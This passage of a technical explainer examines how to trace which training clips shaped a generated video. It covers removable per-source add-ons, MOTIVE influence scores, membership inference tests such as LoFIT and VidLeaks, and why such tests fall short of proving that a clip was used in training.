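Murata and colleagues prove that this kind of removal is exact under three conditions. The shared settings must be the same for every set of sources, each add-on must depend only on its own source, and generation must use only the remaining add-ons. In their tests of seven ways of combining the add-ons, all 72 removals for each way produced a picture bit-for-bit identical to one from a separate process that had loaded only the remaining add-ons.

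In their tests, separate training produced pictures at least as good as those from joint training. With nine synthetic sources, four artists and five characters, the best version drew the requested character in a suitable artist's style 64% of the time. A single add-on trained on all the data did so 21% of the time, and the best earlier method that meets the three conditions did so 26% of the time. When they removed a character, it disappeared from the pictures. When they removed an artist, the pictures usually took on the style of another artist who painted the same subject, as expected from the redundancy argument.

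Having a model for every subset of sources also made it possible to test the LDS directly. Image similarity scored between 0.40 and 0.50, although it gave most of its positive credit to sources unrelated to the prompt. With the twins included, attribution by removing one source at a time had the highest LDS, 0.81, even though removing either twin alone leaves the character in place. A method can therefore have a high LDS and still give individual sources the wrong shares of the credit.

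A studio that fine-tunes a video generator on footage from a few dozen licensed contributors could plausibly adopt this design, though Murata and colleagues tested it only on images. It would not scale to the open web, because each add-on takes up 186 megabytes and needs its own training run. A million contributors would require 186 terabytes and a million training runs. The design also can't be applied to a finished model that was trained on everything at once. Its guarantee doesn't cover the data used to train the frozen model, so if that data included the filmmaker's shot, the model would still have been trained on it after her add-on was removed.

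## Influence scores for video models

Most video generators have a single set of weights trained on all their data, so finding out which clips shaped an output requires estimating their influence from the finished model. Nearly all research on this uses still images. The main exception is MOTIVE, which Wu and colleagues at NVIDIA published in January 2026. It takes a video as a query and ranks training clips by how much they would help a model produce the query's movement. Wu and colleagues built it to help developers choose fine-tuning clips that make movement more convincing. The method takes several shortcuts that suit this use but cause more problems when tracing an output to its source.

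### One gradient per clip

Wu and colleagues measured the method's costs on Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a small version of Alibaba's Wan. Its gradient for a single clip is a list of 1,418,996,800 numbers, which at four bytes each take up 5.7 gigabytes. Gradients for 10,000 clips would fill 57 terabytes. The influence formula also calls for averaging each gradient over many noise levels and multiplying by the inverse Hessian. MOTIVE skips both steps. It computes each clip's gradient once, at a fixed noise level $t^*$ with a fixed draw of noise $\epsilon^*$, compresses it to 512 numbers with a random projection $P$, and scales the result to length 1. A clip's score is the dot product of its short list with the query's, which is the cosine of the angle between them:

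$$\tilde g(v)=\frac{P\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(v;t^*,\epsilon^*)}{\lVert P\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(v;t^*,\epsilon^*)\rVert},\qquad I(v_n,\hat v)=\tilde g(\hat v)^\top\,\tilde g(v_n)$$

Wu and colleagues describe this as replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which amounts to leaving it out. In the earlier example with two weights, the plain dot product put clip A ten times ahead of clip B, and accounting for the curvature reversed that. The cosine gives each clip 0.71, so scaling removes A's false advantage but doesn't put B ahead. Wu and colleagues don't measure how much leaving out the Hessian worsens attribution on video. On images the effect may be large, since TracInCP, which also leaves it out, scored well below TRAK.

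Scaling also discards how much training on a clip would change the weights. A clip the model already denoises well can have the same cosine with the query as one that contains something new to it, though training on the second would change the model more.

Every gradient uses noise level 751 out of 1,000 and the same random noise, so that no clip ranks highly because of a lucky draw. Heavier noise makes the movement hard to see, while at lighter noise the video is almost finished and the gradients mostly reflect fine detail. The ranking from this level had a rank correlation of 66% with a ranking averaged over ten evenly spaced levels. Wu and colleagues conclude that one level is enough, but this seems optimistic because two rankings that agree this loosely can have quite different clips at the top.

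The projection also loses information. The rank correlation with the scores from full gradients was 46.9% with 128 numbers per clip, 74.7% with 512, 75.7% with 1,024 and 76.1% with 2,048, so Wu and colleagues chose 512. The typical error that a random projection to n numbers adds to a cosine is 1/√n, or about 0.044 for 512. If this were the only source of disagreement, a correlation of 74.7% at 512 numbers would imply about 49% at 128, close to the measured value, but about 91% at 2,048. Something else must be lowering the agreement, perhaps the low-precision arithmetic that the team used to save memory.

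Wu and colleagues measured the two errors separately. If the errors are unrelated, the correlations roughly multiply, and the final ranking would have a correlation of about 0.66 × 0.747 = 0.49 with one made from full gradients at ten noise levels.

### Clip length

Without a correction, the scores mostly tracked clip length, with a correlation of 78%. The clips that ranked highest for a floating object had nothing obvious in common. Longer clips probably scored higher because their gradients average over more frames, so the gradients have less random variation and lie closer to the direction that all clips share. This would raise their cosine with almost any query.

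MOTIVE includes two corrections for clip length. One divides each gradient by the number of frames, which can't affect the ranking because scaling the gradients to unit length cancels the division. For example, (6, 8) and (3, 4) both become (0.6, 0.8). The other correction, which converts every clip to 81 frames at 16 frames per second, must be the one that works. It cut the correlation with clip length by 54%, and the top clips for floating then showed waves, surfing and floating objects.

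Eighty-one frames at that rate last five seconds, so a longer clip loses the rest. In the filmmaker's 12-second shot, the wave breaks at the seventh second, and a window taken from the start would miss it. Even a well-chosen window gets only one score, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that still or repetitive stretches can dilute the effect of a brief but important movement on that score.

### Weighting the parts that move

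When MOTIVE scores whole clips, appearance gets in the way of movement. A query that shows a ball rolling across a table may bring up clips of tables. To counter this, Wu and colleagues weight the loss towards the parts of the picture that move. A network called AllTracker follows points through the video and gives the distance $M$ that each pixel travels from one frame to the next. The program rescales these distances to run from 0 to 1 within each clip:

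$$W=\frac{M-m_{\min}}{m_{\max}-m_{\min}+10^{-6}}$$

Pixels that move by 0, 2 and 8 get weights of 0, 0.25 and 1. The program then shrinks the map of weights to the grid of the latent, multiplies the squared error at each position $p$ by the weight there, and averages:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mot}}=\frac{1}{F}\,\operatorname*{mean}_{p}\Big[W(p)\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(p)-\epsilon(p)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $F$ is the number of frames. The gradient of this loss takes the place of the ordinary one in the score. In the lighthouse shot, the rock and sky would count for almost nothing and the wave for nearly everything. Optical flow similarity, by contrast, ignores how fast each pixel moves.

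However, the weights depend on the fastest pixel in the clip. If a droplet moves at 40 pixels per frame and the crest at 8, the crest's weight falls from 1 to 0.2. In a clip that is still except for a slight jitter, the jitter gets full weight. Camera movement is also a problem because it makes the whole picture move. Wu and colleagues reduce the weight of clips in which the map is nearly uniform, but they have not separated the camera's movement from that of objects.

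A more basic limit is that the mask only selects where to measure the error. The model's error on a breaking wave still depends on the colour and texture of the foam as well as its path. A clip with similar foam falling the other way could therefore score well, especially since the weights use distance but not direction. MOTIVE comes closer to estimating influence on the moving regions, including how they look, than on motion alone.

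The method does more than select clips with a lot of movement. Among 10,000 clips, the highest-ranked 10% had an average movement of 3.85, about 4% more than the 3.69 average of the lowest-ranked 10%. The lowest-ranked clips were mostly static shots, shots in which only the camera moved, and cartoons.

The rankings for different movements overlap. Wu and colleagues listed the most influential clips for each of ten movements, such as bouncing, floating and stretching. On average, two lists shared 24% of their clips. The overlap was about 45% for bouncing and floating and 13% for free fall and stretching, whereas random lists would share at most 5%. The pattern was almost the same in two datasets. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the physical similarity of some movements. Another possible explanation is that some clips score well for almost any query, and those clips would be false leads when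 tracing an output.

MOTIVE uses voting to choose one fine-tuning set for many queries. A clip gets one vote for each query on which its score is above a set percentile, and the clips with the most votes go into the set. A clip that scores just above the percentile for three queries therefore ranks ahead of one that is the best match for a single query but falls below the percentile for the rest. This suits a developer who wants a model that handles many kinds of movement. Someone tracing a single video would use the ranking for that video alone.

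### Tests by fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues took 10,000 clips from each of two public datasets, VIDGEN-1M and 4DNeX-10M. They ranked the clips against 50 query videos, five for each of the ten movements, and fine-tuned models on the top 10%. They then had the models generate the same kinds of movement from new prompts and scored the results with VBench, a standard set of automatic video measures. Dynamic degree, roughly the share of videos that contain substantial movement, changed most. The table gives it in percent for two Wan models and LTX-2B, which has a different design. "Most movement" means choosing the clips with the highest average movement. V-JEPA is a video-embedding network that the team used to pick representative clips.

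| Fine-tuning data | Wan2.1 (1.3B) | Wan2.2 (5B) | LTX-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.6 | 42.0 | 36.5 |
| All candidate clips | 42.0 | 45.3 | 38.9 |
| Random 10% | 41.3 | 41.6 | 37.8 |
| 10% with most movement | 40.1 | 44.9 | 39.6 |
| 10% chosen with V-JEPA | 41.6 | 45.6 | 40.2 |
| Top 10% by influence, no motion masks | 43.8 | 43.8 | 41.8 |
| Top 10% by MOTIVE | 47.6 | 48.3 | 45.1 |

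MOTIVE's selection came first on all three models, and it beat fine-tuning on ten times as much data. The masks account for three to five points of its score. Without them, influence scores did worse on Wan2.2 than V-JEPA or just picking the clips with the most movement, both of which need a small fraction of the computing. Motion smoothness, the other measure the team aimed to improve, stayed at 96.3% on Wan2.1 and rose by only 0.1 points on Wan2.2. Wu and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures.

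Seventeen people also judged 50 pairs of videos for each comparison. They preferred MOTIVE's model 74.1% of the time and the base model 13.6% of the time, and the rest were ties. Some of that gap comes from fine-tuning itself, so the comparisons with other fine-tuned models are more informative. MOTIVE won 58.9% to 29.0% against a model fine-tuned on random clips, 53.1% to 32.1% against one fine-tuned on all the clips, and 46.9% to 33.1% against the version without motion masks.

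This is good evidence that the scores help a developer choose data. The paper received an honorable mention at the ICML machine learning conference, and Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) praise it in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* for improving performance with as little as a tenth of the training set.

Tracing an output requires a different experiment, in which researchers would generate a video with the fine-tuned model, remove the clips that rank highest for that video, fine-tune again from the base model and check whether the video changes, as in the leave-k-out tests on images. This looks feasible with 10,000 clips and a model of this size, but Wu and colleagues did not try it.

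They could not have done so with their queries, because the models under study didn't generate the query videos. Clean footage of a single movement is hard to find, so the team made the queries with Google's Veo 3, using prompts such as a ping-pong ball bouncing on a white table, and discarded implausible results. The scores therefore estimate which clips would push Wan towards a video made by Veo 3. Wu and colleagues list tracing a model's own outputs, such as videos with impossible physics, as future work. They also note that the scores ignore classifier-free guidance, so the gradients don't fully reflect how the model behaves when it generates a video.

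A ranking can also be accurate enough to choose a tenth of the data but too inaccurate to find a source. If the true scores are roughly normally distributed, the top 10% average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Clips picked by a ranking with a 49% correlation to the true one would have true scores averaging about 0.86 standard deviations above the mean, which is half the benefit and still far better than a random choice. But the clip it ranked first would probably not have the highest true score.

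### Less noise from the same number of draws

Four months after MOTIVE, Bettencourt, Wu and colleagues (*Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers*, 2026) tested how much the rankings vary with the choice of noise. They used MOTIVE's motion-weighted loss and 512-number projection on the small Wan2.1 model, and compared rankings based on a few noise levels per clip with a reference ranking based on 768.

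They also tried stratified sampling, a better way to choose the levels. It divides the range into as many equal bands as there are draws and takes one level at random from each. Independent draws tend to bunch together, and four of them all fall in the same half of the range one time in eight. The table shows the correlation with the reference ranking.

| Noise levels per clip | Random | Stratified |
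|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.065 | 0.166 |
| 16 | 0.245 | 0.407 |
| 64 | 0.616 | 0.805 |
| 256 | 0.813 | 0.916 |

Stratified sampling with 64 noise levels did about as well as random sampling with nearly four times as many. Drawing more often from noise levels with large gradients, another standard technique, would not have helped much, because the gradients were about the same size at nearly all levels.

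These correlations are surprisingly low for small numbers of draws, which makes MOTIVE's 66% harder to interpret. That figure compares one level with an average over ten, and going by the table, even a ten-level average may be a poor guide to where the ranking would settle. However, Bettencourt and colleagues tested only 11 clips from VIDGEN-1M, taking each in turn as the query and ranking the other ten. If none of those clips had much to do with the others, their true scores would be nearly tied and a little noise could reorder them. A pool of 10,000 is more likely to contain clips that stand out. They also didn't fine-tune a model using the improved rankings, so it isn't known whether less noise leads to better selections.

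The test was small because the gradients take a long time to compute. If each one takes 54 seconds, the time reported per video, then 768 noise levels for 11 clips would take about 127 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor.

### Scores for 100 million clips

Storage is relatively easy. A list of 512 four-byte numbers takes up 2,048 bytes, so the lists for 100 million clips, roughly the number in Movie Gen's video set, would take up about 205 gigabytes and fit on a laptop. Wu and colleagues compared a query with 10,000 clips in 46 milliseconds. At that rate, searching 100 million would take under eight minutes.

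But each list requires a forward and a backward pass through the model on the whole clip. For 10,000 clips this took about 150 hours on one A100, compared with 3 hours for V-JEPA embeddings. At that rate, 100 million clips would take 1.5 million hours on one A100, or just over six days on 10,000 of them. A large developer could do this, and would need to do it only once per model, because every later query takes about a minute. A new version of the model would need new gradients because its weights would be different. Wan2.1-1.3B is also small, and a generator with ten times as many weights would presumably take at least ten times as long.

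Accuracy multiplies the bill. With 64 stratified noise levels per clip instead of one, the same 10,000 processors would need about 400 days.

TIDE, the embedding method from Liu and colleagues, would avoid the backward pass, and its lists for 100 million clips would take about 307 gigabytes. TID, the method it imitates, also avoids the error introduced by random projection, which it doesn't use. Both methods apply in principle to flow-matching models like Wan, but Liu and colleagues tested them only on small images.

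### A ranking always has a first place

If the lighthouse video came from an open model like Wan, the filmmaker could score her own clip against it in about two minutes on one A100. She would get a single cosine similarity and would need scores for other clips to compare it with. If she scored 10,000 storm clips and hers ranked first, that alone wouldn't show that it influenced the video, because one of the clips would rank first even if none had.

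MOTIVE's tests show how convincing such a list can look. Wan did not make the query videos, so no clip in the pool could have been the source of a Wan output. Wu and colleagues still got a full ranking for every query, with sensible clips at the top.

The top score alone is a poor guide because it rises with the number of candidates. If every candidate were unrelated to the query, with a true cosine of exactly 0, the error from the projection would still spread the scores around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.044. The highest of 10,000 scores would be about 0.17, and the highest of 100 million about 0.25. With real gradients, it is even harder to say what counts as a high score, because unrelated clips share some directions and their cosines may not centre on 0.

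Users of a ranking could set a cut-off score, so that it returns "none of these" when no clip scores high enough. To choose the cut-off, they could take generated videos whose source clips they know, remove those clips from the pool, and see how high the best remaining clip scores. Wu and colleagues did not need a cut-off, because a developer who wants the best tenth of a pool of 10,000 clips takes the top 1,000 whatever they score. As with any influence score, a score above the cut-off would not show that the developers had used the filmmaker's clip.

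The most important missing source is the pretraining data. Wu and colleagues rank only fine-tuning clips, partly because outsiders can't get the much larger pretraining sets. Suppose a studio fine-tunes Wan on 10,000 licensed clips and the result generates a wave climbing a wall. MOTIVE would rank one of those clips first even if Wan could already make water climb a wall before fine-tuning. The studio can check this by giving the original Wan the same prompt and starting noise. If the original also generates a wave climbing the wall, the wave doesn't depend on the licensed clips, and its source is in data the studio has never seen.

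## Membership inference: was the clip in the training set?

Membership inference is meant to determine, from the finished model's behaviour on the filmmaker's clip, whether the developers trained on it. Influence scores can't show this. Researchers usually call these tests attacks, because confirming that somebody's scan helped train a medical model reveals something about that person. A rights holder can run the same tests as an audit.

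*DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) describes the standard way to grade a membership inference test as a game. A referee trains a model on a random sample from a population of data. The referee then flips a coin to pick either an item from the sample or a fresh item from the same population, and asks the tester which it is. Because both kinds of item come from the same population, the tester can't tell them apart by studying the item alone and has to use the model. Many published tests didn't draw both from the same population, which makes their results hard to interpret.

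### Lower error on training clips

The simplest signal is the denoising loss, which should be slightly lower on training clips than on new ones because training minimizes it. *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?* (2023) built an early test for image generators on that assumption. *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (2023) reported that a loss-based test on small models of faces and medical images could identify 100% of the training images at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Detection got harder as the training set grew.

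The ideal denoiser returns a weighted average of the training examples nearest to the noisy input, so its error tends to be low for training clips but can also be low for other clips. Suppose each clip is a single number, the training set is 4, 8 and 20, and the tester submits the candidate itself as a lightly noisy input. For 20, the denoiser returns 20, an error of 0. For 15, which is not in the training set, it returns about 20, an error of about 5. But for 6, which is also not in the training set, it averages 4 and 8 and returns exactly 6, so the error is 0, the same as for a training clip.

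Do and Alabi correct for this with a second measurement, crowding, which estimates how widely the training examples behind the average are spread. The spread is 0 for the candidate 20 and 2 for the candidate 6. With both measurements, their test identified up to three times as many CIFAR-10 members as earlier tests did at a 1% false positive rate. The filmmaker's shot could easily be like the candidate 6. If the training set contained forty visitors' videos of the same tower but not hers, the model might still denoise her shot very well.

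### A closer fit to the clip's own caption

Large generators also denoise unseen footage well, so the raw denoising error separates training clips from unseen ones poorly. In November 2026, researchers at Sony and the Korean university KAIST published LoFIT, a test that also uses the caption (Cha, Murata and colleagues, 2026, *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*). Because training fits the model to each clip with its caption, they expected other captions to help little in denoising a training clip and to help more with a clip the model had never seen.

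The tester adds known noise $\epsilon$ to the clip and runs the network on the result with the clip's own caption $c_0$. Then the tester runs the same noisy input with a different caption $c$, which can simply be empty, and calculates

$$r=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_0,t)-\epsilon,\qquad \delta=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_0,t),\qquad v=\frac{r\cdot\delta}{\lVert\delta\rVert}$$

Here $r$ is the error of the prediction under the clip's own caption, and $\delta$ is the step from that prediction to the other one. The number $v$ is half the rate at which the squared error changes at the start of the step, so a negative $v$ means a small move towards the other prediction reduces the error.

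Suppose the noise is (1, 0), and the network predicts (0.9, 0) with the clip's own caption and (1.2, 0.4) with an empty one. Then $r$ is (−0.1, 0), $\delta$ is (0.3, 0.4) with length 0.5, and $v$ is −0.03 / 0.5 = −0.06. The empty caption gives a much worse prediction, with a squared error of 0.20 against 0.01, but moving the own-caption prediction 12% of the way towards the empty-caption one lowers its error from 0.01 to 0.0064. For a training clip, this kind of move should help less, so $v$ should be closer to zero or positive. The LoFIT score is the average of $v$ over several noise levels, noise draws and alternative captions.

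Looking only at the start of the step helps a good deal. An earlier test, CLiD, used the whole difference in loss between captions, which also depends on how far apart the two predictions are. That distance was about the same for members and non-members. On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, the whole difference gave an AUC of 0.813, and LoFIT gave 0.935 from the same predictions.

LoFIT doesn't need the model's weights or gradients, but the tester must be able to submit noisy inputs and read the network's noise predictions. The filmmaker could do this with an open model such as Wan, but commercial services return only finished videos.

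### Fine-tuned and pretrained models

The table gives the AUCs that Cha and colleagues measured. Every model except Stable Diffusion v1.5 went through an extra round of fine-tuning for the experiment, and for those models membership means being in the fine-tuning data. LAION-mi is a test set for membership in Stable Diffusion's original training data.

| Model | Data | Denoising loss | LoFIT |
|---|---|---|---|
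| Stable Diffusion v1.4, fine-tuned | Flickr30k | 0.524 | 0.935 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, fine-tuned | COCO (photographs) | 0.527 | 0.954 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, fine-tuned | Pokémon drawings | 0.576 | 0.896 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, pretrained only | LAION-mi | 0.527 | 0.602 |
| CogVideoX-2b (video), fine-tuned | Anime-Shooter | 0.580 | 0.948 |
| CogVideoX-2b (video), fine-tuned | OpenVid | 0.504 | 0.656 |
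| Wan2.1 (video), fine-tuned | Anime-Shooter | 0.515 | 0.610 |
| Wan2.1 (video), fine-tuned | OpenVid | 0.502 | 0.604 |

The fine-tuned image results are trustworthy because Cha and colleagues split each image dataset at random into members and non-members, as in the game, but their task is much easier than the filmmaker's. The training settings imply that the fine-tuned models trained on each Flickr30k photograph about 32 times, each COCO photograph about 100 times and each Pokémon drawing about 120 times. In a separate run on Flickr30k, LoFIT's AUC rose from 0.917 after about 32 passes to 0.994 after about 64. By contrast, Liang and You (2024) report in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* that Stable Diffusion v1.5 trained on each of its pretraining images roughly once.

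Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on 633 Pokémon drawings. Their best test identified 99.5% of the drawings at a 1% false positive rate. On the original model's training images, none of their tests identified more than 2.51% at that rate, where guessing would identify 1%.

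How many times a model trains on an example seems to matter more than whether it does so in pretraining or fine-tuning. Liang and You tested Kohaku-XL, a model that its developer fine-tuned on 5.2 million comic images in a single pass. They drew members from the training images and non-members from images the developer had held out of the same collection. Three loss-based tests had AUCs between 0.498 and 0.505, no better than random guessing. With only one pass, the difference in loss between members and non-members is probably smaller than the variation from one noise draw to the next. This fits the earlier finding that memorization sets in after a model has trained on each example a certain number of times.

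The video results are harder to explain. LoFIT did very well in only one of the four cases, and both Wan2.1 results look like the one for pretrained Stable Diffusion. At a 5% false positive rate, it identified 11.2% of the Anime-Shooter members and 10.5% of the OpenVid members on Wan2.1, about twice as many as guessing would. Cha and colleagues don't report the size of the fine-tuning sets, so the number of passes may or may not explain the differences. The only alternative caption they used was the empty one, which kept the test to 24 network runs per video. I would expect worse results for pretraining clips, which get far fewer passes than clips in a small fine-tuning set. Nobody seems to have tested this on a current video generator.

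The filmmaker would also lack the training caption. All the results in the table used training captions, which developers rarely publish. When Cha and colleagues replaced them with captions from BLIP-2, an open captioning model, and used rewrites of the BLIP-2 captions as the alternatives, LoFIT's AUC on Flickr30k fell from 0.935 to 0.684. On LAION-mi, the best result with BLIP-2 captions was 0.564.

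### Tests that use only the outputs

Other tests need only the generator's output. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests an image by rewording its caption. A language model writes variants that change a word or two, the style of the description, or an object in the scene. The generator makes a picture from each variant, and the score comes from the pictures most like the candidate. If the generator learned in training to link the caption and similar captions to one image, the reworded captions should still produce something like it. The idea is sensible, but the effect is small, with an AUC of 0.571 when Cha and colleagues ran the test on pretrained Stable Diffusion v1.5.

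In January 2026, Wang and colleagues published VidLeaks, the first membership test for text-to-video models. The auditor starts with only the candidate clip. Google's Gemini Pro writes a caption for it, and the generator under test makes several videos from that caption. VidLeaks then measures how closely the videos resemble the clip and how much they vary from one another.

To measure resemblance, it compares each generated frame with the clip's keyframes, a few frames that a standard video tool picks out, and averages only the best matches. If a frame's similarities to five keyframes are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the top three average 0.8, while all five average 0.54. Wang and colleagues reason that a model stores a few striking moments and not whole clips, so including the poor matches only makes membership harder to detect. Comparing whole-video embeddings instead gave results between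 0.475 and 0.572, close to guessing.

To measure variation, VidLeaks scores how steady the scene stays within each generated video, by comparing every frame with the one before it and with the first frame:

$$C_i=\tfrac12\big[\cos(\phi(G_i),\phi(G_{i-1}))+\cos(\phi(G_i),\phi(G_1))\big]$$

It then takes the standard deviation of $C_i$ across the repeated generations for each frame, and averages over frames. Low variation counts as a sign of membership. But some videos are easier to generate consistently than others. A generator could produce a steady scene every time from a caption such as "static shot of a lighthouse" without having trained on the filmmaker's shot. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same objection for models that describe videos, whose outputs are unstable for long clips with a lot of movement whether or not the model trained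 on them.

Wang and colleagues tested three levels of auditor knowledge. At the first, the auditor has clips known to be in the training set (members) and clips known not to be (non-members), and trains a classifier on both. At the second, the auditor has only known non-members and looks for clips whose scores stand out from theirs. At the third, the auditor has only the generator's outputs and adds the two signals with fixed weights. AnimateDiff adds movement to an image generator, Mira is a video model trained end to end, and InstructVideo was trained further on a reward for pleasing results. Each cell gives the AUC, followed by the share of members caught at a 1% false positive rate. The last row is a blind baseline, a classifier trained only on embeddings of the candidate clips, without using the generator.

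| Auditor has | AnimateDiff | Mira | InstructVideo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known members and non-members | 0.935, 50% | 0.875, 12% | 0.980, 45% |
| Known non-members | 0.887, 28% | 0.853, 9% | 0.982, 59% |
| Outputs only | 0.829, 13% | 0.777, 5% | 0.970, 62% |
| Blind baseline, no generator | 0.684, 3% | 0.821, 7% | 0.753, 2% |

The AUCs look high for a test that uses only a model's outputs, but the share of training clips it catches varies widely, and on Mira it misses 95% of them. Wang and colleagues call the first level, where the auditor has labeled clips, a theoretical upper bound. Yet on InstructVideo, an auditor with no labeled clips catches more training clips at a 1% false positive rate than one with hundreds, probably because figures at this threshold are unstable.

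### Members and non-members from different places

The blind baseline, a classifier that never uses the generator, should have an AUC of 0.5. It scores higher because Wang and colleagues took the members from the models' training sets, WebVid-10M and MiraData, and the non-members from a different collection, Panda-70M. On Mira, the baseline reaches 0.821, not far below the full attack's 0.875. It also does better than the outputs-only test, though it learned from labeled examples and the outputs-only test did not.

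Wang and colleagues give three replies. First, they argue that the difference between datasets can't drive the attack, because the blind baseline does best on Mira, where VidLeaks does worst. Second, at a 1% false positive rate, VidLeaks catches 12% to 50% of members, while the baseline catches only 2% to 7%. Third, members and non-members show different patterns in resemblance and variation. The second reply is the strongest. For AnimateDiff and InstructVideo, the gap is too wide for the baseline's features to explain. For Mira, however, VidLeaks catches 12% and the baseline 7%, a difference of about five videos in a test set with about 100 members.

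None of the replies addresses the possibility that the attack does use the model but detects the style of its training set rather than the particular clip. A generator trained on WebVid's stock footage will tend to make videos that look like stock footage, so they would resemble a WebVid clip more than a Panda-70M clip even if the developers had left that WebVid clip out. InstructVideo may be an example. Wang and colleagues think its training on animal videos explains the difference between its members and non-members, and a model that mostly makes animal videos should reproduce an animal clip better than a random one. Testing on held-out clips from the same source would settle whether the attack detects the clip or the style.

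The captions raise a similar doubt. On AnimateDiff, with labeled examples, VidLeaks had an AUC of 0.891 with the captions used in training, 0.935 with captions from Gemini Pro and 0.981 with captions from Doubao, a ByteDance model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training captions are short and vague, and that a detailed caption brings out more of what the model stored. That may be right, but LoFIT showed the opposite pattern, losing most of its power without the training captions. If training had tied a clip to its caption, that caption ought to be the best prompt for reproducing the clip. Perhaps a detailed caption just lets the generator reproduce more of any clip in a style it knows well. Whatever the reason, the choice of captioning tool can shift the result this much, even though it has nothing to do with the clip's history.

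Researchers had found the same flaw in tests of other models. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024), classifiers that never used the model outperformed the best published attacks on all eight test sets, which covered text and captioned images. One set took members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. At a 5% false positive rate, the best attack identified 43.2% of members, and a classifier that only counted words identified 94.7%. The flaw could also affect the second level of VidLeaks, because Wang and colleagues suggest using videos made after the model's training cutoff as known non-members, and newer footage differs from older footage in cameras, resolution and subject matter.

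The LAION-mi dataset shows how hard the flaw is to remove. Stable Diffusion's training data had no held-out portion, so Dubiński and colleagues took non-members from a related collection with non-English captions, which they machine-translated. They discarded about 75% of the candidates as likely duplicates of training images. A simple classifier could still tell the two groups' captions apart 90% of the time, so they trained a series of classifiers and kept only the members that these misclassified as non-members. After this filtering, a classifier did little better than guessing.

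Das and colleagues beat the published attacks on this dataset by looking for rare strings of characters. For example, a non-breaking space appeared in 0.30% of the members' captions and in none of the non-members', because the translation program never produces one. Their classifier identified 8.9% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 2.5% for the best attack in Dubiński and colleagues' tests. Members and non-members were similar on average but had different outliers, and outliers determine the result at a low false positive rate.

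Cha and colleagues also found that members' captions matched their images better than non-members' captions did. A score of how well they matched, computed without the generator, separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.668. After they discarded images until both groups had the same distribution of scores, that AUC fell to 0.503. The AUC of Qi and colleagues' rewording test fell from 0.611 to 0.571 on the same members. More worryingly, the rewording test separated the non-members they had kept from those they had discarded with an AUC of 0.635, higher than either of its AUCs for finding members.

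LoFIT's 0.602 comes from the matched set, so it avoids this problem. But the matched set still has the translated captions, and LoFIT feeds captions to the model. Cha and colleagues report no caption-only classifier for the matched set, so part of the 0.602 could come from the translation. The reliable remedy, as Das and colleagues argue, is to test on models whose developers chose the training data at random from a larger pool and held out the rest. A video developer could do this easily by setting aside a random 1% of its clips before training.

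### What a flag is worth

Even a 1% false positive rate is hard to measure reliably. Wang and colleagues had about 500 members and 500 non-members per model, and kept a fifth of them for testing the classifier at the first level. One percent of the roughly 100 non-members in that test set is one video, so a single odd clip can move the threshold. Thresholds can also fail on new data. Liang and You trained a classifier on Stable Diffusion's gradients and set its threshold for a 1% false positive rate, but on fresh images from the same source it wrongly flagged 27% of non-members.

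Suppose the rates are right and a test works as VidLeaks does on Mira at the first level, catching 12% of members and wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. The chance that a flagged clip really is a member also depends on $p$, the chance that it was one before the test:

$$P(\text{member}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.12\,p}{0.12\,p+0.01\,(1-p)}$$

If one in 1,000 submitted clips was in the training set, then among 100,000 clips, 100 are members and 99,900 are not. The test flags 12 of the members and 999 of the non-members, so a flagged clip has a 12 in 1,011 chance of being a member, about 1.2%. If half the clips were members, as in experiments with equal numbers of members and non-members, the chance would be 12 in 13, about 92%. The one-in-1,000 rate may be more realistic for someone who has a shot online and no particular reason to think that a developer collected it.

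Even a better test leaves membership unlikely when the prior is low. VidLeaks detected 62% of members on InstructVideo using only the model's outputs, but with a prior of one in 1,000, a flag at that rate still means only about a 6% chance of membership. Other evidence can help more than a better test. If the filmmaker learns that the developer downloaded half the videos on the site where she posted her shot, her prior is near one half before she runs any test, though a flag would still fall short of proof if nobody had reliably measured the false positive rate. A negative result gives her almost no information. On Mira the test misses 88% of members, so an unflagged clip with a prior of one half still has a 47% chance of membership.

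### Membership and the disputed video

Even if the filmmaker established that the developers had trained on her shot, or on the fan's repost, which a test would probably not distinguish from it, she would still have to connect the footage with the lighthouse video. Some resemblance follows from the prompt, which asks for a white tower with a red band and a wave from the left. Neither membership test can help her make the connection, because neither uses the lighthouse video as an input, and her clip would get the same score whatever that video showed. LoFIT uses the model's noise predictions for her clip, and VidLeaks compares her clip with new videos that the auditor makes from a description of it.

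Even an accurate membership test doesn't show which training items influenced a particular output. At a 1% false positive rate, LoFIT flagged about 4,500 (45%) of the 10,000 Flickr30k photographs in one fine-tuning set. Those flags are the same for every picture the model makes, so they give no reason to connect a particular picture with one flagged photograph over another. Liang and You argue that a claimant trying to prove copying has to show substantial similarity between the output and original elements of her work, while a membership test gives only a yes or no about whether the work was used in training.

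## What it takes to prove that a clip was used

To convince a judge that a developer trained on her shot, the filmmaker needs what Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) call a training data proof, which shows a third party that a model trained on particular data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, they argue that no membership test, present or future, can supply one for a large commercial model. They accept three other kinds of evidence, two of which work only if she marked the shot before posting it.

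### Why a membership test falls short

A flag is weak evidence that a developer used a clip unless the test would rarely flag a clip the developer hadn't used. To be fair to the developer, the accuser therefore has to show that the test's false positive rate is low.

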